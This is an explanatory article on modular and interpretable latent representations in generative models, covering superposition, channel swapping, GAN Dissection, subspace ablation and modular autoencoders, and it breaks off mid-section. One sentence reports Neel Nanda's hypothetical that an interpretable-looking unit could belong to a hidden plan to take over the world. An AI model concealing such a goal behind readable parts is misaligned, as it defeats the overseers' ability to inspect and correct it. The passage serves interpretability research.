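# Modular interpretable latent representations in generative models

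## What are modules, latent representations and monolithic generative models?

A generative model learns a distribution over data, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new samples from it. To turn an input, such as random numbers or a prompt, into a picture or text, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers. These numbers make up its latent representation. They are not observed in the data, and the model produces its output from them. Anyone with access to the model can print these numbers and still not know what they represent.

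In research on modular interpretable latent representations, designers divide a generative model, or its latent representation, into modules, which are designated parts that they can change separately from the rest. They try to give each module a meaning that people can recognise and name. The usual alternative is a monolithic model, a single network trained without assigning meanings or functions to its parts.

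The running example is a collection of pictures, 64 pixels by 64, each showing one object on a plain background. The object is a cube, a ball or a cone, and the object and background each have a colour. Each picture consists of 12,288 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel), but the object's shape, its colour and the background colour determine almost everything in it. These three are the generative factors, the properties that vary across the data. In a disentangled representation, different factors are stored in different variables or groups of variables, so a person could find the object's colour in one place and the background colour in another.

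### How four kinds of model turn numbers into output

A variational autoencoder, introduced in 2013, consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder takes a picture and returns a mean and a spread for each of a few latent variables, say ten. The program draws a value for each variable from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder turns the ten values back into 12,288 pixel values. To make a new picture, the program skips the encoder, draws ten numbers from a standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1) and decodes them. The decoder has no other input, so those ten numbers determine the colours and shapes in the picture.

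Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $z$ is the list of latent values. The encoder gives $q(z \mid x)$, the distribution of latent values for that picture, and the decoder gives $p(x \mid z)$, the probability of the picture given the latent values. The distribution $p(z)$ is the standard bell curve. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the picture from the latent values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q(z \mid x)$ is from the standard bell curve. It is subtracted, so the objective favors latent values distributed much as they would be without a picture. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger value gives the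 beta-VAE.

For bell curves the divergence is a sum of one term per latent variable, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the spread. A variable that carries no information about the picture stays at mean 0 and spread 1, so its term is zero. Suppose another variable carries the object's hue, and that for some red cube it has mean 2 and spread 0.1. Its penalty, which is $\beta$ times its term, is about 3.8 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 15.2 when $\beta$ is 4. The variable is worth using only if, on average, it improves the reconstruction term by more than its penalty. A large $\beta$ therefore pushes the model to use few variables and use them efficiently. The hope behind the beta-VAE is that the most efficient solution uses one variable per factor, although the formula has no terms specific to factors such as hue or shape.

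A generative adversarial network consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores how likely a picture is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to raise the scores of its own pictures. The discriminator is not needed after training. The latent representation consists of the random list and the generator's activations, which are the values its internal units take as it produces the picture. Because there is no encoder, finding the list that would reproduce a given picture of a red cube requires a separate search or an encoder trained later.

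Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. During training, the network learns to estimate the random noise that has been mixed into real pictures, in amounts from slight to total. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it estimates, until a cube on a background is left. Many diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which an autoencoder's decoder then expands, and many also take a text prompt as input. A diffusion model has no short list of numbers like the variational autoencoder's ten. Its state at each step is as large as the picture or its compressed version, and the network's units take new values at every step, so the object's colour may be represented in different places at different steps.

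A language model would produce the scene as words, "a red cube on a grey background". Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how text is split into chunks called tokens, which are converted to numbers and passed through layers of artificial neurons until the final layer yields a token. Repeating the process yields a sentence. In a transformer, the usual design, each position in the text has a long vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Some of those results come from multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, whose units each compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries, apply a fixed nonlinear function and write the result back to the stream. The model uses the last vector to score every possible next token, and the program picks one according to the scores.

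### Why the units of an ordinary network are hard to read

Some units in trained networks respond to only one concept, such as red or cubes. Many others appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

For several years the leading explanation has been superposition. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a large layer has room for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, with some overlap between directions, provided that the features rarely occur together.

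Two units can represent three shapes if each shape has its own direction. Suppose a cube sets the units to (1, 0), a ball to (−0.5, 0.87) and a cone to (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first unit then responds to all three shapes and doesn't represent any one of them. A later layer can still recover the shape by measuring how far the activations point along each direction. A cube scores 1 for "cube" and −0.5 for the other two, and a cut-off at zero, which many networks apply, removes the negative scores. If a picture contains both a cube and a ball, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those shapes scores only 0.5. This interference doesn't occur when each picture contains one object. The same arrangement works for unrelated features as long as they rarely occur together, but a person who looks at one unit at a time sees an arbitrary mixture of features.

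However, units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two units encode only the brightness of the object and the brightness of the background, one as their sum and the other as their difference. Both units respond to both factors, yet there are as many units as factors, and anyone who finds the right axes can separate the two factors exactly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains in a glossary that having more features than neurons forces neurons to be polysemantic, but that polysemantic neurons do not imply more features than neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes this explanation.

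Researchers now dispute how unreadable the units are. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 units in a version of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 units, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, meaning GPT-4 judged that it accounted for most of what strongly activated the unit. Results like these pushed many researchers towards sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations using a larger set of directions, only a few of them active at once.

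Nick Cammarata, who launched the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a unit comes to respond to related things during training, as when a unit for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". He attributes much of the rest to InceptionV1's architecture. He reports that with later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

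Cammarata's figures for language models are less settled. In Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a unit, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of units that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning, although the tools and the standard of judgement have also changed since 2023.

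Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He seems right about labels. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning because one grew out of the other, a person who knows the unit only as "the iy unit" will fail to predict when it activates. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary.

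How easily a person can interpret a model also depends on how many units they would have to read. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the technical paper that followed the essay found that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 units for each token in the active parts of one Qwen model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. The post's own test, which has not been formally reviewed, measured how many units 23 open models needed to hold the rise in error at the same level. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, 21.5% against 37.9% across the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many units per token as the smallest. These results don't settle whether each unit has a single meaning, but they suggest that tracing one prediction through a large model means reading a great many units, however clean they are.

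Superposition may also occur outside the MLP units. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like it occurs in the residual stream, the vector that runs between the layers, where the need for compression is greater. In the MLP units, she argues, the overlap would create too much noise. If she is right, the MLP units could be readable even if the individual numbers in the residual stream are not. Any narrow latent vector would be under similar pressure to compress.

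The dispute matters for modular design because the case for building modules in usually starts from the premise that an ordinary network is tangled. That premise is weaker than it was in 2023, but it has not been refuted. Image generators may differ from the networks studied, since InceptionV1 recognises images rather than generating them and the other counts come from language models.

### Four things that people call modular

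Even when a model represents a factor in one identifiable place, that place may span several units. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* surveys findings that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. Hue runs in a circle, from red through green and blue back to red, so a single number can't track it without a jump somewhere. A part that represents colour will therefore usually need several variables.

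In its narrowest sense, "modular" describes a latent vector that the designer splits into blocks. Of the ten latent variables in the example, three might represent shape, four object colour and three background. The decoder can still be a single undivided network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Machine Learning*, call this modular representation. They distinguish it from a modular model, where separate parts of the architecture handle separate functions, and from modular reasoning, where explicit logical steps produce the answer. They propose chaining all three together in language models.

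Other researchers use "module" to mean a subnetwork with an assigned role. For example, one part of the generator paints the object and another paints the background, and all the parts are trained together. *Modular Deep Learning* (Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023) describes such systems in terms of modules that can be updated locally, a routing function that chooses which modules handle a given input, and an aggregation function that merges their outputs. A designer who already knows what each module is for can fix the routing by hand. Otherwise the routing has to be learned, which brings problems such as instability and module collapse, where a few modules end up handling all the inputs. Learned routing also leaves the modules' functions unlabelled. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, mainly so that the model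 can grow without more computation per token. Such a model is still monolithic in the sense used here unless somebody also assigns each expert a function.

The word also covers models that are trained separately and combined afterwards. One model might learn only objects and another only backgrounds, with a rule for merging them into a picture. This sense can overlap with the previous one. Ruder and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language that lacks annotated data for training a grammatical parser. Engineers can train one module on Guaraní and another on parsing in other languages, then put both into the same shared network to parse Guaraní sentences. Separate training makes a part easy to reuse and replace, but it doesn't by itself make the inside of the part readable, since each part can be a small monolith.

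Finally, there are groups of units that researchers find inside a network after ordinary training. Finding and naming them is post-hoc interpretation, because nobody designed the network to contain them. In the literature that Ruder and colleagues survey, clustering methods find such groups, and training on several tasks at once seems to encourage them. But other work in the survey found that a network tends not to reuse a subnetwork for similar sub-tasks, or to combine it with others for more complex ones. One study also found that clustering units by the input they receive gives different groups from clustering them by what they contribute to the output, so a group can look like a module by one measure and not by the other.

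### Control, names and understanding

For all four kinds of modularity, researchers tend to promise that the model will become more interpretable. This can mean that people can control the output, name the latent variables, or understand the computation, and researchers often don't distinguish between these meanings. Wang and colleagues, for instance, write that disentangling makes it "easier to understand and control the model's internal working process", as if one came with the other.

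Control is the easiest property to achieve, since anyone who types "a red cube" into an image generator controls the output without knowing a single latent variable. A latent variable can also have a name without giving control over what it names. Suppose that the seventh latent variable follows the object's hue perfectly across the data, so people label it "hue", but the decoder depends on another variable that carries the same information. An intervention, which means setting an internal variable to a chosen value and observing how the output changes, would reveal the problem, because the cube would stay red when the seventh variable was set to green. For the same reason, a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes predictions pass through named variables, needs more than good labels.

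Suppose the cube turns green every time we intervene, so the label is correct and the control works. There may still be a decoder with millions of weights between that variable and the pixels, and nobody may be able to explain why green cubes come out with softer edges than red ones. Understanding the computation requires a faithful explanation, one that correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on the model, including on the units inside the decoder. The 2023 scores from OpenAI did not test this, since they measured how well a description accounts for what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the output.

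Nanda has a similar worry about the newer results, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers may understand some of what a unit does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. He suggests that a unit that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

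## Does a readable latent variable make the network behind it readable?

Even when one latent variable reliably controls the cube's hue, the decoder's first layer may mix all ten latent variables into each of its units. Changing that variable then changes every unit a little, and nobody can identify the part of the network that colours the cube.

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) criticized research on disentangled representations because a model can have latent variables that people can name even though no part of its network is responsible for any of them. They wanted networks with identifiable parts so that people could interpret them piece by piece and recombine the parts to make pictures unlike the training data, such as an object in front of a background it had never appeared with.

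### Extrinsic and intrinsic disentanglement

A generator's computation can be cut at any hidden layer. The latent vector $z$ first determines the layer's values $v$, and the rest of the network turns $v$ into a picture. Take some change $T$ to the picture, such as making the object green. Besserve and colleagues call the change extrinsically disentangled if changing a single latent variable produces it:

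$$T(g(z)) = g(T'(z))$$

Here $g$ is the whole generator and $T'$ alters one entry of $z$. The change is intrinsically disentangled if altering a chosen group of internal variables produces it:

$$T(\tilde g(v)) = \tilde g(T'(v))$$

Now $\tilde g$ is only the part of the generator after the cut, and $T'$ leaves every variable outside the group alone.

Another reason to look inside the network is that real properties are often correlated. Most generators draw their latent variables independently of each other, so two properties controlled by separate latent variables must also be independent in the generated pictures. Skin colour and hair colour are correlated in photographs of people, so a model that matches the photographs can't give each its own independent latent variable. Variables inside the network don't have this restriction, because two of them can depend on the same latent variable.

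Part of a network can also be useful for editing images without a matching latent variable. In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) identified the channels that influence hair in the last hidden layer of a face generator. They changed the weights that convert those channels into red, green and blue, which made the hair fluorescent but kept the haircut the same. No single latent variable controlled hair colour, and fluorescent hair is at best very rare in the training photographs.

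### When a group of units counts as a module

A hidden layer can take only those values that some latent vector produces. Besserve and colleagues call a group of internal variables modular when every value the group can take can occur together with every value the remaining variables can take. In symbols, the set of possible values of the layer is a Cartesian product:

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_{E} \times \mathcal{V}_{\bar{E}}$$

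where $E$ is the group and $\bar{E}$ is everything else in the layer.

Let $z_1$ be the brightness of the object and $z_2$ the brightness of the background, each free to take any value from 0 to 1. If two hidden units hold $z_1$ and $z_2$, the possible pairs fill a square, and each unit is a module. If the units instead hold $z_1$ and $z_1 + z_2$, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2, but the possible pairs fill only half of that 1-by-2 rectangle. For example, the pair (1, 0) can never occur, because it would require $z_2$ to be −1. Anyone who sets the first unit to 1 while the second is at 0 therefore gives the later layers an input that no allowed values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ could produce.

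The next layer can still subtract the first unit's value from the second's, recover $z_2$ exactly and produce the same images. The latent variables are equally readable in both networks, but only one network has modules in the layer containing these units, so a readable latent vector doesn't guarantee readable units.

The definition depends only on which combinations of values are possible, not on how often they occur. Suppose the two units hold $z_1$ and $z_2^{\,1+z_1}$, with both latent variables uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The second unit averages 1/2 when $z_1$ is 0 and 1/3 when $z_1$ is 1, so the units are statistically dependent. But every pair of values between 0 and 1 is still possible, so both units are modules. Similarly, a network could have separate modules for skin and hair colour and still reproduce the correlation between them.

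A module in this sense need not have a meaning. For example, a unit that determined both the object's shape and its colour would be a module if it combined freely with the background, even though a person would struggle to name what it represented.

Besserve and colleagues prove that changing a module within its own range always gives an image the model could have produced without the change. They call such an intervention "faithful" to the model, which is different from an explanation being faithful. They also show that any values of two groups of channels can occur together if the groups depend on entirely separate latent variables. Ordinary generators usually don't meet this condition because their first layer connects every latent variable to every channel, so they had to look for modules by experiment.

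### Finding modules by swapping channels

Besserve and colleagues use convolutional networks as generators. Each layer's values form a stack of small grids, called channels, and the network computes each channel by applying one set of weights at every position in the image. The researchers treat a channel as one internal variable.

To examine a group of channels, their program generates pictures from two random latent vectors and records the group's values during the second. It then regenerates the first picture, replacing the group's values at the chosen layer with the recorded ones before running the remaining layers. They call this hybridisation. If the group encodes only the background, the hybrid shows the first picture's object on the second picture's background. Recorded values stay within the group's usual range, whereas an arbitrary large number could saturate the units downstream.

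To find where the group matters, the program next subtracts the first picture from the hybrid and averages the size of the difference at each pixel over many pairs of pictures and the three colours. It ignores the sign because a swap may brighten a pixel in one pair and darken it in another, and the two effects would cancel. The result is a grey image, called the influence map, that is bright wherever swapping the group changes the picture.

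Even a layer of 32 channels has over four billion possible groups, so the program starts by making one influence map per channel. It smooths each map, marks roughly the brightest quarter of the pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, and stacks the maps into a table $S$ with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product:

$$S \approx WH$$

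The researcher chooses $K$, the number of rows in $H$. Each row is a template, such as "the border of the image", and $W$ records how much of each template a channel's map contains. Neither $W$ nor $H$ has negative entries, so templates can't cancel each other and tend to represent parts of the image. The program assigns each channel to its strongest template, and the channels that share a template form a candidate module.

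Besserve and colleagues prove that the factorisation recovers the true modules in a simple model with one hidden layer if each module affects some area of the image that no other module affects. For example, this condition would hold if only the background reached the border and only the object reached the centre.

But the method groups channels by where they act, and the object's shape and colour affect largely the same pixels. In the running example, it might well separate the object from the background, but it would not easily separate colour from shape.

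### Faces, birds and bears

The first test used a beta-VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With three clusters, the templates matched the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the face cluster put the second person's features under the first person's hair without visible seams.

To check that the clusters were stable, Besserve and colleagues randomly split the influence maps into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so the runs shared one third of the maps. The runs gave over 90% of the shared maps the same label when the number of clusters, $K$, was 3, but agreement dropped considerably when $K$ was 4. This supports their choice of three clusters, though they made it by hand, and some channels had maps that spread over several regions.

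The beta-VAE's penalty on its latent variables may not have produced these modules. The penalty was probably weak, since the listed value of $\beta$ is only 0.0005, though its strength also depends on how the code scales the reconstruction term. A generative adversarial network with a similar layout and no such penalty also gave three stable clusters. Its clusters had less obvious names. One joined the eyes and mouth to the top of the head, another held the rest of the face, and the last combined the sides of the image with the hair and background. Swapping them still produced good-looking hybrids, so a group of channels can be easy to swap even when it is hard to name.

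In BEGAN, a deeper network that generates higher-resolution faces, a swap had a noticeable effect only when it changed channels from the same cluster in two successive layers. One module then transferred hair, another the eye contours, nose and mouth, and a third the eyelids and the shape of the face. Besserve and colleagues compared the resulting hybrids with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is smaller when two sets of pictures cause similar activations in an image-recognition network. The hybrids were 2 to 16% further from real photographs than ordinary BEGAN pictures were.

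They also tried BigGAN, a larger generator trained on the many object classes of ImageNet, and again found that changing two successive layers was more effective. Mixing a cock with an ostrich changed the background but left a very similar bird in the foreground. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree, and also a creature with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour.

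These hybrids fit the definition only loosely. BigGAN would probably never produce a teddy-koala from one class label, so the swap that made it went outside the range of images BigGAN normally produces. Besserve and colleagues accept that such swaps can give either an artefact or a useful extrapolation.

Strict modules may be rare. The beta-VAE's latent vector has 128 numbers, while a group of channels can hold thousands of values computed from them. If those values are enough to work out the whole latent vector, they also determine every other channel, so the group's values can't be combined freely with the rest. The experiments show only that some groups can be exchanged and the picture still looks plausible.

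### Starting from the names

Besserve and colleagues use no labels until a person looks at the clusters, whereas Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used labels throughout *GAN Dissection*. They generated indoor and outdoor scenes with Progressive GANs and had a separate network label every pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, or as an object part or a material. They then enlarged each channel's activations to the size of the picture, marked where they were strong, and measured how much that area overlapped with each label. In a dining-room generator, one channel matched tables of many colours and materials, seen from many angles.

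Overlap between where a channel is active and where an object appears doesn't show that the channel causes the object, so Bau and colleagues also switched channels off and on. Setting 20 of the 512 channels in one layer to zero, a different 20 for each type of object, removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. The same method shrank tables and chairs but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs define a conference room, so the generator never learned to leave them out.

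This kind of knowledge has practical uses. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 channels that caused visible flaws. Switching them off cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random channels left it nearly unchanged at 43.17.

The readable channels were concentrated in the middle of the network. Almost no channel in the first layer matched an object. In one of the living-room generators, objects appeared in layers 4 to 7 of 14, and from layer 10 onwards the channels matched materials, edges and colours. A search at one layer can therefore miss modules at another. The available labels also limit what the search can identify. One channel responded consistently to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, but the method couldn't name it because the labelling network had no label for them.

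Bau and colleagues switched on 20 "door" channels at different places in pictures of churches. This added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the wall, but had no visible effect in the sky or on trees. Someone who knew only that the channels are labelled "door" and can produce doors would wrongly predict a door in the sky. Some later computation cancels the signal, and Bau and colleagues say they don't know how.

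All these generators date from 2018 or earlier, and most image generation now uses diffusion models. In a diffusion model, researchers would have to specify the denoising step as well as the channels for a swap or a switch.

### Modules that no single unit shows

Both methods move whole channels, so they would miss a module spread across many units in different proportions. In Section 1's example, two units hold the sum and the difference of two brightnesses, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees is enough to separate the two brightnesses. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such hidden modules at three levels.

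At the unit level, the program may only sort the units into groups. At the orthogonal level, it may first rotate the activation space. At the linear level, it may first apply any invertible linear map that keeps distortion within a limit, so it can also stretch and skew the space. This helps with a pair such as $(z_1, z_1+z_2)$, whose possible values form a slanted parallelogram. No rotation turns the parallelogram into a rectangle, but subtracting the first coordinate from the second does.

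At each level, the program searches for three subspaces (sets of directions in activation space), one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. Saha and colleagues call a split modular if deleting A's subspace harms A but leaves B intact, and deleting B's does the reverse, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

The index subtracts the larger of the two unintended accuracy losses from the smaller of the two intended ones, and counts negative results as zero. A loss is intended if it falls on the task whose subspace was deleted. One experiment used recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step, to classify either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Accuracy started at 87.2% on both tasks. Deleting the motion subspace cut motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Deleting the colour subspace cut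 colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28.

The table gives the main results. For the image and language models it uses other scores, described below.

| Network and functions | Score if nothing separates | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softplus units, two unrelated tasks | 0 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
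| Recurrent, tanh units, the same tasks | 0 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, tanh units, motion and colour | 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |
| Swin-Base, style | 1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, syntax | 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning | 0 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Softplus and tanh are functions that a unit can apply to its weighted sum. The unrelated tasks are responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Earlier researchers looked at the tanh networks' units and concluded that these networks had no modules. The second row shows how much that conclusion depends on the chosen axes.

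The scores for Swin-Base, an image-recognition model, come from searching for similar pictures within one subspace at a time. The score of 16.1 means that a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as those in the content subspace did. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, the program searched for sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning. The syntax score of 0.95 means that searches in the meaning subspace found the grammatical match only about 5% as often as searches in the syntax subspace did.

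These searches are weaker evidence than deletion. They show that one can read style from one subspace and content from another, but not that the model uses the subspaces that way. The abstract describes both pairs as separating "under subspace ablation", but Saha and colleagues deleted subspaces only in the recurrent networks and list behavioural tests of the other models as future work. The recurrent networks and Swin-Base don't generate pictures or text, so the new evidence about generative models comes entirely from searches in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia language models.

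In the motion-and-colour networks, a readable latent variable does not make the network readable. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion, and another for the colour. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation, so a person could label them with some confidence. But deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which means the networks hardly depend on either. The linear maps reached their full effect only with about 15 to 20 dimensions per subspace.

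### When an intervention misleads

In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues tested whether a sufficiently flexible map could create a separation that isn't there. Flexibility alone doesn't explain their results. Learned maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps with the same amount of distortion scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, when one task contained the other or when two tasks shared their core computation. No linear map scored above about 0.05 in those cases.

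An intervention can also create the effect it is meant to detect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first unit equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would affect the output twice as much as changing the third. The third equals the input and normally determines the output by itself. An experimenter runs the network on inputs 0 and 1, then copies into the first run only the part of the change that lies along an equal mix of the first two units. This raises both units by a half. Only the second affects the output, which rises by 1, just as it would if the third unit had been copied instead. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction, when the second unit is always zero without the intervention.

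Deletion can have the same problem. When the input is 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Removing the same mixed direction changes the units to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0 because the second unit, which is always 0 in normal operation, now cancels the third.

This can also happen in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result from the earlier paper in which copying one direction inside an MLP block cut a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, whereas copying the entire block gave −8% on the same measure. Such effects may still be meaningful, as other researchers argued in a reply that the newer paper reports, but they don't show which route the network normally takes.

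The swaps of Besserve and colleagues avoid this problem because they set whole channels to values that the channels really take, so an inactive channel stays inactive. However, they miss modules that don't line up with whole channels. Saha and colleagues can find such modules, but their controls address flexibility and don't show whether deleting a subspace activates a normally inactive part of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends a useful further check, which is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and see whether the effect remains.

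### Is it still worth building modules in?

Saha and colleagues also weaken the usual case for modular design, but for a different reason than Cammarata. Even if he is wrong and ordinary units are tangled, the network's computations can still be separable.

Finding the modules afterwards has its own drawbacks. Besserve and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters, Bau and colleagues needed a network that could label pixels, and Saha and colleagues needed known tasks or pairs of examples that differ in one respect. With labels, researchers find the factors they already had in mind, and the rest stays in the residual. In the motion-and-colour networks, deleting the residual lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so it contained more than noise. The search may also fail for no obvious reason. Content and style separated in most of the image model families that Saha and colleagues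 tried, but hardly at all in ResNets, a very widely used family.

Training can also erase a network's modular structure. Besserve and colleagues show why with a simplified model in which two successive layers multiply the same list of numbers. Suppose the process that made the data multiplies by (4, 1) and then by (1, 4), for a total of (4, 4). Ordinary training on noisy data moves both layers towards (2, 2), which gives the same total, so the two can't be told apart from the training data. But if the two entries in the first layer are swapped, the true process gives (1, 16), while the trained network still gives (4, 4).

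Something similar seems to happen in a real face generator. Stretching the activations of a middle layer moved the eyes apart and mostly kept their size, as expected if the network placed the eyes in one step and drew them in another. The same stretch at a finer layer left slight artefacts after 10,000 training steps and worse ones after 40,000 more. Adding a penalty that keeps successive layers independent limited the damage. This supports enforcing modularity during training, and designers can also do so throughout a network.

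Dividing the latent vector into labelled blocks does not provide this protection on its own. The decoder can still compute $z_1 + z_2$ in its first layer and undo it in the next. To make the network modular, the designer also has to restrict the decoder, for instance by giving the object and the background separate subnetworks whose outputs are combined only when the picture is assembled.

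## How are image generators built from parts that each hold one factor?

Designers who want one part per factor have to choose where in the network to combine the parts' outputs. They can split only the latent vector and have a single decoder turn all of it into an image, or they can give each factor or object its own computation and combine the results only at the pixels. Combining them later lets a person assign more of the network to a particular factor, but it tends to make the images less realistic.

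### One code for each factor

Valenti and Bacciu (2022), in *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement*, split only the latent vector. The encoder of their Modular AutoEncoder turns a picture into a separate eight-number code for each generative factor. In the running example, these would be a shape code, an object-colour code and a background code. A single decoder reconstructs the picture from all three codes.

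Each code gets its meaning from its prior, the distribution that training pushes it towards. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses one standard bell curve for everything. Valenti and Bacciu's priors are mixtures with one bell curve for each value the factor can take:

$$p(z_i) = \frac{1}{V_i}\sum_{v=1}^{V_i} \mathcal{N}(\mu_{i,v}, \sigma^2_{i,v})$$

Here $z_i$ is the code for factor $i$, and $V_i$ is the number of values the factor can take. The shape code would have three bell curves, for cubes, balls and cones. To place the "cube" curve, the program encodes a small set of labelled pictures and takes the mean and variance of the cubes' shape codes. A discriminator, like the one in a generative adversarial network, then compares the encoder's codes with draws from the mixture, and the encoder learns to make its codes indistinguishable from the draws.

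This arrangement needs fewer labelled pictures. With ten object colours and ten background colours, the running example has 300 combinations but only 23 bell curves (3 + 10 + 10), and each labelled picture helps to place three of the curves. An earlier method by the same researchers used ten labelled pictures for each combination in most of its tests.

Another network, the relational learner, edits pictures. It takes the codes and an instruction such as "change shape", and learns to move the affected code into the new value's cluster while keeping the others in theirs. The hardest test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn pictures of an object in a room, with 12,000 combinations of factor values. The new method got 63.3% of these edits right with 1,000 labelled pictures, while the earlier method got 12.4% right with 12,000 labelled pictures. On the easiest version of dSprites, a set of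 flat shapes, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.4%, but the new method had 1,000 labelled pictures and the earlier one only 270.

A person can read a picture's factors by checking which cluster each code falls into, but the decoder is as opaque as any other. The paper's disentanglement scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Valenti and Bacciu converted each code into a factor value before scoring it, so the scores don't measure how the raw numbers are arranged. The mutual information gap is high when one variable carries much more information about a factor than any other does. On dSprites it fell from 0.994 to 0.972, although the paper claims that every score improved.

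### What a shared decoder can undo

Section 2's objection to labelled blocks also applies to these codes. The shared decoder can mix factors that the encoder separates, so editing the colour code may also change the shape.

In *Independent Modular Networks*, Damirchi, Agostinelli and Jamshidi (2023) tried to make some modules hold an object's shape and others hold whatever modifies it, such as colour and orientation. Five "identity" modules never receive the picture. Each learns one matrix during training and uses it for every picture. Five "compositional" modules receive the picture, and each returns a matrix that depends on it. The program multiplies one identity matrix by the matrices of one or more compositional modules, and a single shared decoder turns the product into a picture. During training, the program tries all 155 combinations for every picture, keeps the one with the best score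 and updates only the modules in it.

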